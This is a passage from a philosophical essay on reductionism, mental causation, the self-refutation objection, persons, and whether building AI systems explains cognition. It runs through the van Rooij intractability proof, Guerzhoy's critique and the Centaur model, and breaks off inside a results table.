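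Sober thinks the atomic story does explain the result. It would be a mistake to say that the peg got stuck because it was green, since its colour had no influence on what happened. The atoms did have an influence, so someone who describes them all has explained too much rather than nothing. Sober compares this with smoking, which causes cancer through particular chemicals in the smoke. Even if different cigarettes contained different harmful chemicals, a chemist who identified them would help explain why smokers fall ill. Putnam held that a more general explanation is objectively better, because scientists are looking for laws. Sober answers that there are also laws about the small parts.

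Sober seems right that both are explanations, and which is better depends on the question. If the question is why the peg swells in damp weather and jams in the square hole, the better answer is what water does to the wood's fibres. If the question is why the peg fits one hole and not the other, the better answer is its shape, because that answer is shorter and the listener can learn from it what could change without affecting the result. Lugg points out that a reductionist might accept all this and give up little, because the theoretical claim requires only that one science's laws can be derived from another's, whether or not the derivation is a good explanation.

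### Money and minds

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made a similar argument about whole sciences. His example was Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and cheap alloy coins have the same face value, people spend the alloy and hoard the silver. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But people have paid with shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and a physical description that covered every possible payment would be an endless list of alternatives. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if this list matched any category in physics.

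Lists of different physical conditions joined by "or" don't make good laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrate, and it is another law that friction produces heat. Nobody thinks there is a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat. If economists replaced the word "money" with a list of all the physical things that serve as money, they would have nothing general left to say about it.

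Fodor expected psychology to be like economics, in that events of the same kind can differ physically. Brains may reach the same psychological end by many neurological means, and a computer might reach it without any neurons. He therefore accepted token physicalism, the claim that every psychological event is a physical event, but doubted that every *kind* of psychological event corresponds to a kind of physical event. On his view, people would still need psychology even if neurons were large and brains were on the outside of the head, because neurologists don't sort events into the kinds that psychologists need.

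This also explains why psychological rules have exceptions. Someone who wants tea and believes that the kettle is in the kitchen will usually go there, but not if she has a stroke on the way. A neurologist can explain the exception, and the psychologist does not have to change the rule.

Fodor presented this as a judgement about how the world would probably turn out. It looks less safe than it did in 1974, because some of the standard examples of different machinery doing the same mental job have weakened. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim also argued that it is puzzling for two things with nothing physical in common to obey the same law. Shells and banknotes can do so because people accept both in the expectation of spending them. For minds, the explanation would have to be functional. For example, any system that corrects its predictions by the temporal difference rule will learn in much the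 same way whether it consists of cells or transistors.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim is better known for arguing that if Fodor's picture is right, thoughts have nothing to do. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, illustrate the argument with experiments by Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology. The researchers recorded from neurons that encode a monkey's intention to reach for something, such as a piece of fruit. From the neurons' firing rates, a computer program predicted which of eight targets the monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so the monkey can have the same intention with different patterns of activity. Suppose that it now reaches for the fruit. Applied to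 this case, Kim's argument goes as follows:

1. The intention is not identical with the pattern of firing that carries it, because the monkey could have had the same intention with a different pattern.
2. The intention depends on the monkey's physical state, so it couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different too.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, it is the pattern of firing.
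4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that depends on it causes that effect.
5. Therefore the intention did not cause the monkey to reach.

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, shows the appeal of the fourth premise, the exclusion principle, with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. A twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn giving orders, and as he gives them, windows light up, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises. But the clock's cogs would have made it strike anyway, so his orders contributed nothing. If the neurons were already going to move the monkey's arm, its intention seems to contribute nothing either. In 1874 Thomas Huxley drew this conclusion about people, writing that the feeling of willing an act does not cause the act and is only a symbol of the brain state that does.

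Kim himself avoided the problem by rejecting the first premise. If the intention *is* a physical state, it can cause whatever that state causes. But one then has to explain in what sense a person and an octopus, or the same monkey on two different days, can be in the same mental state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that the argument also threatens every other property that different physical systems can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. By the same reasoning, a heart's pumping wouldn't move blood, because its molecules would already have moved it. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must be flawed. Others reply that we still need to know how a heart's pumping or a monkey's intention can be a cause when the molecules are sufficient to produce the effect.

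### The pigeon that pecks at red

Yablo's answer is that causes should be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to produce them and no more. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet target, the proportional cause is the target's being red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at a crimson target, and "coloured" is too broad, since it ignores blue. The exclusion principle seems to get this backwards. It implies that the target's redness did nothing, because being scarlet was sufficient for the peck and the redness comes with being scarlet.

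If a brain state is a specific way of having a thought, as scarlet is a specific way of being red, then one can cause an action without ruling out the other as a cause. The monkey's intention may even be a better candidate for the cause of its reaching than the exact pattern of firing, because the monkey would still have reached for the fruit if a slightly different pattern had carried the same intention.

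The reply depends on that comparison, and *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the comparison fails. For example, nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but a brain might contain two states at once that both realise the same thought. List and Menzies point out that a scarlet thing has to be red, whereas many physicalists think the link between brain states and thoughts holds only in possible worlds sufficiently like ours.

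A further difficulty for Yablo is that he makes proportionality a condition of being a cause at all, so he has to deny that the target's scarlet colour caused the peck. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), which summarises part of a book by the philosopher James Woodward, describes an objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a machine displays 6 when its dial is at either 3 or 22. It would be odd to deny that turning the dial to 3 made the machine display 6 just because turning it to 22 would have done so too. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his view, the claim that scarlet caused the peck leaves out the useful fact that other reds would have worked too.

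Woodward's version is easier to believe, but it gives thoughts a smaller role in explaining action. In this version, the pattern of firing also causes the monkey to reach, and the intention's only advantage is that we can learn more from it about when the monkey would reach.

### What would have made a difference

List and Menzies define a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold in all relevantly similar situations:

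- whenever F is present, G is present;
- whenever F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference to her recovery. "More than 50 milligrams" is too broad a description of what made the difference, because 100 would not have cured her, and "exactly 150" is too narrow, because 200 would have cured her too.

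The monkey's intention passes this test if the monkey reaches for the fruit whenever it intends to and not otherwise. The exact pattern of neural firing fails the test, because without it the monkey could have had the same intention through another pattern and still reached. In that case the intention is the cause and the pattern is not, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion. But if the arm would not have moved under any other pattern carrying the same intention, the pattern would make a difference too, and both would be causes. List and Menzies conclude that whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the facts of each case and not on the meaning of "cause".

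The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the idea that neurons and thoughts explain different things. Someone can hail a cab in many ways. The exact state of her brain may explain why her arm rose at a particular angle, while her belief that a cab is coming explains why she was hailing one. This idea makes it sound less strange to say that the firing that sent signals to the monkey's muscles did not cause its reach.

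A more serious objection is that the intention may accompany the neural activity that causes the reach without contributing to the reach itself. Perhaps the monkey wouldn't have reached without the intention only because removing it also removes that activity. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the intention while leaving every neuron as it was, which is impossible if Kim's second premise is true.

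This is awkward for interventionists, who say that one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second. They have to add that the neurons carrying an intention need not be held fixed when the intention is changed. The exemption seems fair, because a carpenter can't change a peg's shape without moving some of its atoms either. But *Exclusion Excluded* reports a lively debate about whether interventionists are entitled to reject the exclusion principle this way.

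The principle is most convincing when two possible causes are separate, like the boy in the cupola and the cogs in the clock. Kim's own statement of it, quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, applies to "complete and independent" explanations, and he declined to define either word. An intention carried by neurons is hardly independent of them. Raatikainen (2018) goes further, arguing that Kim's argument doesn't fit any systematic theory of causation.

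The woman at the party can therefore say that she left because she decided to, since if she had decided to stay, she would have stayed. Kim's argument still counts against the idea that her decision adds a force of its own to what her neurons do. It also counts against the idea that the felt quality of pain has effects if, as dualists believe, that quality is something beyond the brain's workings. Kim came to think that beliefs and desires could be reduced to their functions, but that the felt qualities of experience could not, and that they have no effects.

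### Does reductionism defeat itself?

A belief might affect what someone does and still be unreasonable. If reductionism is true, a reductionist's belief in it results from the motion of molecules, and it may seem that nobody has any reason to trust that belief. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1927 that if the motions of atoms wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose his beliefs were true, including his belief that his brain was made of atoms. C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane in *Miracles* (1947), in a chapter arguing that anyone who believes only nature exists has undermined his own reasoning.

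In the revised edition of 1960, Lewis distinguished two meanings of "because". If Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, the lobster caused the illness. If we say that Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, we are giving evidence, since staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis thought that a belief is rational only if the person holds it because she sees that the evidence supports it. But if physical causes fully explain every belief, it is hard to see what difference the evidence could make.

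Yudkowsky argues on Read the Sequences that a belief can result from moving molecules and still be trustworthy, as when someone's socks cause her to believe she is wearing them.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related reply to Lewis in a 1948 Oxford debate. If we learn that someone's belief came from a fever or from wishful thinking, we trust it less, because these would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. It doesn't follow that every physical cause discredits a belief. Lewis rewrote the chapter after this debate.

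Yudkowsky's example is about perception, but logic is a harder case. A woman may believe that there is no largest whole number because it is always possible to add one. Unlike a pair of socks, this fact reflects no light and sends no signals to her brain. We also can't ask what she would have believed if there were a largest number, because there couldn't be one. Shalizi's notebook page *Reductionism* mentions logic and mathematics as possible exceptions to the rule that all explanations are reductionist. The chemistry of chalk explains why it is white, but not why a matrix (a grid of numbers) written with it has no inverse.

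Yudkowsky's answer covers logic only if it can explain how physical events can follow reasons. The chess program in his essay *Angry Atoms* provides a start. The program works out its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to them. It scores the positions it reaches, perhaps by counting pieces, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. Suppose one move wins a pawn, worth one point, but lets the opponent take the queen, worth nine, while another move wins and loses nothing. The moves score −8 and 0, so the program does not take the pawn.

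A chess program may decline to capture a pawn because doing so would lose its queen. Every step in the program's calculation is also a change in some transistor. Both explanations are correct because engineers arranged the transistors so that their changes follow the rules of chess and arithmetic.

A brain might follow logic in a similar way. Suppose a woman believes that her key is either in the drawer or in her coat. She finds the drawer empty and concludes that the key is in her coat. If she had found the coat empty first, she would have concluded that the key was in the drawer, and she can reason the same way about a cat and two baskets. For this to happen, her neurons' activity only had to change in line with what follows logically from her beliefs, without any logical truth physically acting on them. To explain why she is right so often, we have to mention the rule she follows, just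 as we have to mention the peg's shape to explain why pegs of wood and copper behave alike.

Nobody designed the brain to be logical, however, and Lewis doubted that natural selection would make it logical, because selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive. An animal that reasons well about predators probably lives longer. It is less obvious that selection would make anyone reliable about metaphysics, so reductionists have some reason to be modest about their metaphysical claims. People also can't check their own reasoning without using it, but this would be just as true if an immaterial soul did the reasoning.

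Another part of Lewis's objection is that a list of what someone's neurons did doesn't include a standard of good reasoning. Her neurons obey the laws of physics whether she reasons well or badly, so to call her reasoning a mistake, we have to compare it with such a standard.

### Persons and "nothing but" claims

Some philosophers think that, like this standard, much of what matters about people doesn't appear in a scientific description of them. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1962 that people now have two pictures of themselves. In what he called the manifest image, the world contains persons who perceive things, think about what to do and hold one another to their promises. In the scientific image, it contains particles and other things that scientists postulate to explain what people observe. Each picture is meant to be complete. Sellars trusted science to determine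 what exists, but he thought that calling someone a person both describes her and counts her as a member of a community with rights and duties. He therefore wanted to keep the language of persons and join it to the scientific image.

In "Freedom and Resentment", also from 1962, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson looked at how people respond to one another's good or ill will. If a man steps on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent only the contempt. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings also depend on what we take the other person's will to be. Strawson contrasted these responses with an "objective attitude", in which someone sees a human being as something to manage, cure or train. A nurse may need to take this attitude towards a delirious patient who hits her. But someone who takes it completely can talk to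 the other person without being able to really quarrel or reason with them.

The British philosopher Mary Midgley objected to claims that people are "nothing but" their parts. Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, made such a claim in 1994. *Francis Crick's Deliberately Provocative Reductionism*, by Murphy, quotes him telling readers that their joys, sorrows, memories and free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". Midgley compared the world to a large, badly lit aquarium that people can see only through several small windows. A neuroscientist sees something real through one window, and a friend or a biographer sees something real through another. Someone who insists that only one window shows the truth ends up knowing less about the aquarium. Midgley also thought that people who make "nothing but" claims often present a low opinion of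 people as a scientific result.

Weizenbaum wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) after he was dismayed to find psychiatrists proposing that programs like ELIZA might treat patients. He distinguished calculation, which follows rules, from judgement, which involves choosing what to care about. He thought people learn judgement by living human lives, with bodies, families and losses. He conceded that computers could produce legal rulings and psychiatric opinions, but argued that people ought not to give computers tasks that require wisdom when nobody knows how to make them wise.

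These writers make different objections, but two logically independent theses recur. One is that nobody could derive the personal view of human beings from the scientific view. The other is that the scientific view displaces the personal view.

### Could anyone derive persons from neurons?

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that descriptions of neurons could replace talk of thoughts and reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that we work out what other people believe by assuming that they are more or less rational. If a man looks at heavy rain and takes an umbrella, we suppose that he wants to stay dry, because that makes sense of his action. Describing neurons requires no assumption that they are rational. Duties are even further from neuroscience, since no list of facts about a man's brain implies that he owes his sister an apology.

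Compatibilists, who think the scientific and personal views can both be true of the same person, can accept this. Economists can't derive Gresham's law from physics, but they don't contradict physicists. Putnam also argued that nobody could deduce the existence of capitalism from the structure of brains, because capitalism depends on circumstances that are accidental from a physicist's point of view. Compatibilists can use Lugg's reply that the same is true within physics. Newton's laws alone don't imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion. We also need to know that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that they are far apart, and these facts are accidental relative to Newton's laws.

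The apology is a harder case than Kepler's laws because we would need a principle about what brothers and sisters owe each other as well as more physical facts. But a complete description of the man's immaterial soul wouldn't imply that he owes an apology either. The gap between facts and duties would exist whatever people were made of, which supports Putnam's view that soul-stuff is irrelevant. Compatibilists, like everyone else, still have to explain where duties come from.

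### Does the scientific view crowd persons out?

Kim's argument can be extended to persons. If neurons explain everything a person does, there seems to be no room left for reasons or responsibility. The replies to Kim apply here too. Strawson adds that we excuse people on particular grounds, for example because they didn't know what they were doing, somebody pushed them, or an illness took away their self-control. That a person's brain obeys physical laws is not an excuse of this kind, because it is equally true of everyone, including the people we hold responsible.

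If a gentle man becomes violent and a scan reveals a brain tumour, most people would blame him less. A sufficiently good scan of an ordinary bully would also show neurons causing his behaviour, so it may seem unfair to excuse only the man with the tumour. The compatibilist's best answer is that the tumour has damaged the man's ability to respond to reasons. The bully still has this ability. He would stop if a policeman walked in, and he could come to see how much he is hurting someone. His neurons enable him to do so. On this view, responsibility depends partly on what a person's brain can do, so neuroscientists may discover that some people we now blame could not have responded to reasons.

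Even if the two views are consistent, someone who gets used to describing people as mechanisms may come to treat them that way. Compatibilists can point out that nobody has to choose between the views. A doctor can explain her brother's depression by his brain chemistry and still feel hurt when he forgets her birthday. An explanation can even make people kinder, as when a mother learns that her son's rages come just before his seizures and stops taking them as insults. Strawson thought that people could take the objective attitude sometimes, but could not keep it up always and with everyone. These examples show that people can hold both views, but not how often they manage it. Only experiments can show whether mechanistic descriptions change how much people blame one another.

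Weizenbaum's concern doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. A court could replace a judge with a program that passed the same sentences, even if everyone involved still believed in persons and reasons. The defendant would no longer face someone who knows what it is to lose years of a life, and who might be ashamed of having been unjust. A reductionist can share this concern, because even if a judge's brain is a mechanism, it doesn't follow that any mechanism with the same output could take her place.

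## Does building something that thinks mean understanding thinking?

Someone might write a program that gives defendants the same sentences a human judge would, and still have no idea how human judges decide. But many scientists and philosophers have believed that the best way to understand a thing is to make one, and some have applied this to minds.

### Making as a way of knowing

The idea that we understand what we make got its classic form in 1710, when the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote that "the true is precisely what is made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that he was arguing against René Descartes, who took clear and distinct ideas to be the source of truth. Vico thought that knowing a thing fully means knowing how it came to be made. He later built a science of history on this principle, since people made their own laws, languages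 and customs.

Vico didn't think the principle helped anyone understand the mind. He wrote that the mind does not make itself, so it does not know how it is made. An engineer who built a mind would escape this objection, but only for the mind she had built. She would still not know whether people's minds work the same way.

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, he left a similar thought on his blackboard at the California Institute of Technology: "What I cannot create, I do not understand" (*Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death*, photograph, 1988, Caltech Archives). This makes creating a thing necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. The apprentice who copies a cash register cog by cog can build one without understanding it. Taken literally, even that requirement is too strong, since astronomers can explain eclipses without making them. Feynman may have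 meant, more reasonably, that to understand a result he had to be able to work it out for himself on paper.

In a 1995 passage quoted in *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025), Dennett contrasted building a robot by any means that works with reverse engineering, in which you "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works". The best argument for this view of building as proof is that a program stops when it reaches a missing step. A theorist writing in prose may overlook such a gap, for example by relying on a part of the mind that is itself intelligent without explaining how that part works.

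That argument was strong when programmers wrote every step, as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA. It is weaker for today's AI models, whose developers choose the layout of a network and a training procedure but not the billions of numbers that training sets. Something in the finished model does the little person's work, but the developers may understand it no better than the theorist did.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

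In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a more modest case for building. The book describes imaginary machines that start very simple and gradually become more complicated. Shalizi notes in a review that people could build all of them, and that engineers built some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

A very simple machine can look afraid. One example is a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each of its two wheels. Each sensor is wired to one motor, and more light makes that motor turn faster. Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 6 on the left sensor and 4 on the right, and each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading it receives. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the left wheel moves at 6 and the right wheel at 4, so the cart veers right, away from the lamp, and slows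 down as the light fades.

Crossing the wires makes the left wheel move at 4 and the right wheel at 6, so the cart veers left until it faces the lamp. Both readings then rise as it approaches, so it keeps speeding up toward the lamp, which Braitenberg called aggression.

In another version, the wires are uncrossed and light slows the wheels. Each wheel's speed is 10 minus the reading it receives, so the left wheel moves at 10 − 6 = 4 and the right wheel at 10 − 4 = 6. These are the same speeds as the aggressive cart's, so it turns the same way. The two carts behave differently only as they get closer to the lamp. When both sensors read 8, the aggressive cart is moving at 8 centimetres a second and this one at 2. Braitenberg used the word "love" for the way this cart comes to rest in front of the lamp.

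Someone who saw only the turn could not have told love from aggression. Braitenberg called the general lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page by a programmer who simulated the carts, it means that it is much easier to invent a structure that produces some behaviour than to guess the structure from the behaviour. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a page from Brown University's computer science department, attributes this to the fact that several different machines can behave in the same way.

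The person who wires the aggressive cart fully understands why it charges the lamp. She has also learned that two crossed wires can produce what looks like hatred of lamps. But she hasn't learned why moths fly at lamps. Her cart gives her one possible explanation, and she has to study moths to find out whether it is right, which is harder than building the cart.

### The three claims of makeism

Many cognitive scientists accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation or that researchers can understand it as one. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, defend this view as useful but object to conclusions that people draw from it, which they call makeism. They have three claims in mind:

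- people can remake cognition in a computer;
- remaking cognition is enough for explaining or understanding it;
- explaining or understanding cognition requires remaking it.

The claim that understanding requires remaking is the least plausible. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, whom Guest and her co-authors quote, wrote in 2013 that replicating a mechanism in another medium is the only way to make sure that we understand it. But people can understand something without having made sure that they do. They can also learn about minds without building anything. For example, a mathematician can show on paper that a theory is wrong as it stands if it implies that shoppers choose their groceries by a calculation that would take a brain a thousand years. It seems fair to expect someone who understands a mechanism to be able to describe it fully enough for a builder to follow, even if no builder has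 the time or materials to make it.

The apprentice is also a counterexample to the claim that remaking something is enough to understand it. Engineers who copied a brain neuron by neuron would still have to explain how it works, though the copy would be much easier to study because they could pause it, change one connection and start it again. A program that someone has written step by step is better evidence of understanding, because it shows that those steps are enough to produce the behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues approve of simulations that show how a mind could work, but they object when researchers conclude from them that minds do work that way.

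That leaves the claim that people can remake cognition at all. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that this is possible in principle but not in practice.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a source of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and both are written as strings of ones and zeros. The number *n* is the greatest length of a situation. From these examples Ingenia must find a program *A*, no larger than some fixed size, that meets this condition:

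Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. For example, if 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, chance is 1 per cent. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that does something human-like 1.01 per cent of the time is good enough. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

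Other assumptions that favour the engineer are that cognition is computation, that the data contain no mistakes, that Ingenia can use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and that a suitable program exists.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. At a billion steps a second, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a thousandth of a second when *n* is 100, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

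To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

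The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no program can do better than chance.
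5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so the fast method for Ingenia's problem can't exist either.

Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on unproven assumptions about computation that nearly all experts believe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human but will go wrong in an exponentially large number of situations.

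### What the proof leaves open

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap at the second step. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from people, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer could imitate efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour quickly and still be useless on those samples. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which computer scientists have known in roughly that form since the 1980s.

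If the gap didn't matter, the same proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. We could replace "situation" with "picture" and "behaviour" with "bright or dark", and the mathematics would stay the same. Yet this is trivial to learn. Guerzhoy's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. They succeeded because photographs have a lot of structure, and the networks' design suited it. Human behaviour has structure too. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely type random letters.

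A defender of the proof might answer that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything could be. Guerzhoy considers a person who enciphers messages with a secret random key. No learner could predict the result without the key, but this isn't an interesting failure, and another person couldn't predict the result either. The learner's task might become much easier if the examples included the person's working.

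Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real problem must be harder than Ingenia's, because real data are messy. Guerzhoy replies that their version of the problem is easier in some ways but harder in another, because the method must work for any source of data. He seems right, and as it stands the proof doesn't establish its conclusion about human behaviour. But he acknowledges that he hasn't shown that learning human behaviour is feasible.

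Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either a basic assumption of computer science would be wrong or something extremely improbable would have happened. This is good evidence against the claim that making minds is intractable in general. It is weaker evidence about Ingenia, because evolution had billions of years and didn't work from examples of human behaviour.

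AI systems in 2026 hold long conversations, carry out long programming tasks and prove results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. No such success could refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit. But the practical conclusion has become very hard to believe. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that existing systems don't meet even the low standard in Ingenia's problem. A program that picked each next word at random from a list of 50,000 would match a human writer about once in 50,000 attempts, but language models match one far more often.

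Their word "decoy" could still apply in a narrower sense. A machine that proves a theorem no human could prove has reached a human level in mathematics by behaving unlike people. Developers also reward many current models for correct answers, which is a different aim from Ingenia's. So the achievements of 2026 show that machines can do much of what minds do, but aren't evidence that they do it the way people do.

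In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument for impossibility, that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores because models may have seen the questions in training, the tests may be badly made, and developers may tune their models to the tests. These are good reasons to distrust a score, but they don't explain how a machine could find a proof that nobody had found before.

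### Porcelain and the System/360

Suppose someone builds a machine that behaves like a person. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers are often confused about what would make it a copy of a mind, because people have copied two very different kinds of things.

Chinese potters made porcelain for centuries before Europeans could. European governments sent spies to find out how, and European potters tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. Workshops in Florence made a softer imitation in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. The Jesuit missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles described the Chinese method in letters home in 1712 and 1722. A potter could compare a new pot with a Chinese one for whiteness, hardness and the way light passed through it. Each match was further reason to think the two were the same material. Only a few recipes work,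 and a near miss suggested trying a slightly different one.

IBM's System/360 was a family of computers that went on sale in 1965. In 1967 the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy it so that they could run IBM's programs. Using spies, licences and their engineers' existing knowledge of computers, they had their first machine by 1971. A copy succeeded if it ran every program that the original ran and gave the same output for the same input. An unlimited number of internal designs could have passed this test. The East German ES-1040, for example, could line up as many as six instructions in advance, and its instruction logic apparently came from no Western machine. A failed program showed that something was wrong with a copy, but not necessarily what to change.

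According to Guest and colleagues, many cognitive scientists call the mind a computer but test their models of it as if it were porcelain. They train an artificial neural network to recognise objects, find that its activity predicts activity in a monkey's or a person's visual cortex, and conclude that the network works as the brain does. But if the mind is a computer, a machine that works differently inside could perform the same function, and two laptops of the same make could be running different programs. Guest and colleagues accuse the researchers of accepting multiple realisability in principle but forgetting it when they treat their own model as one of very few candidates. They don't recommend consistently treating the mind as a computer like the System/360 either, since nobody designed the brain and there is no recipe for it.

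The warning is good, but the contrast is too sharp. A scientist who asks which procedure a human brain uses is asking about a particular physical thing, so its insides are relevant. The comparison with laptops is also misleading, because a brain stores much of what it has learned in the connections between its cells. Two brains with identical connections would probably have learned the same things. So although a correlation between a network and a brain shows very little by itself, it can support a theory that predicted it if rival theories didn't.

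### Two ways to multiply

Multiplication shows what the rival theories might be. A woman who multiplies 37 by 24 the way most schools teach works out 37 × 4 = 148 and 37 × 20 = 740, then adds them to get 888. Her neighbour, who never learned the times tables, keeps doubling 37 to get 74, 148, 296 and 592, which are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times 37. Since 24 is 8 + 16, he adds 296 and 592 and also gets 888.

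Two systems can use different methods to do the same calculation on pairs of whole numbers. Their answers will agree for every pair, so an investigator needs evidence beyond correct answers to tell which system uses which method. Van Rooij and colleagues make the same point about sorting a list, which many different procedures can do.

Mistakes are one kind of evidence about which method someone is using. If the woman forgets to carry the 2 when she multiplies 7 by 4, she writes 128 instead of 148 and ends up with 868. If her neighbour writes 75 instead of 74 for his first doubling, he carries the mistake into every later line, so he adds 300 and 600 and gets 900. One mistake isn't enough to identify the method, but a few dozen probably would be.

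An investigator could also time them. To multiply 37 by 32, the neighbour doubles five times and adds nothing. To multiply it by 31, he doubles only four times but then has to add five numbers together, so he should be noticeably slower with 31 than with 32. The woman does four small multiplications in both cases, and if anything she should find 31 easier, because multiplying by 1 is easy.

An injury would also show the difference between them. If it destroyed the woman's memory of the times tables but left her able to add, she could no longer use her method, while her neighbour, with the same injury, could still use theirs.

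Looking inside their heads would help less than one might expect. Suppose a scanner could detect the numbers people are thinking of, and it found 148. Both methods produce 148, so this correlation wouldn't show which one a person was using, though people might be tempted to declare a match. Finding 740 or 592 would be much more informative, because each appears in only one of the methods. Changing the 148 to 149 while the person was working would be better still. The woman would add 149 to 740 and get 889, while her neighbour would double 149 to 298, double that to 596, and add the two to get 894.

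None of this would prove that the investigator had thought of every possible method. A third person might memorise a huge table of products, look up each answer, and pause for as long as the neighbour would have taken. The investigator would then wrongly conclude from the timing test that she multiplies by doubling. But if a small injury made her get 37 × 24 wrong and every other product right, the best explanation would be that she uses a table.

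## What have models and copies of minds taught about minds so far?

Tests that tell two ways of multiplying apart were easy to design because both ways were already known. Researchers who model minds don't start with a list of possible methods. The easiest thing for them to check is whether a model predicts what people do, but this can show little about how people do it. *From Prediction to Understanding*, by Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick, gives the example of a neural network trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The network predicted orbits very accurately but failed at closely related physics problems. It had apparently found a way to predict orbits without using Newton's laws, even though the laws are simple and had produced every orbit in its training data.

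### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human behaviour across much of experimental psychology with one model, Centaur. They wrote out 160 experiments in plain English, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. They made Centaur by further training Llama, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

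Each model's score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, averaged over all the choices. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every choice people made a probability of about 64 per cent would score 0.44, and one that always gave two options 50 per cent each would score 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
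|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
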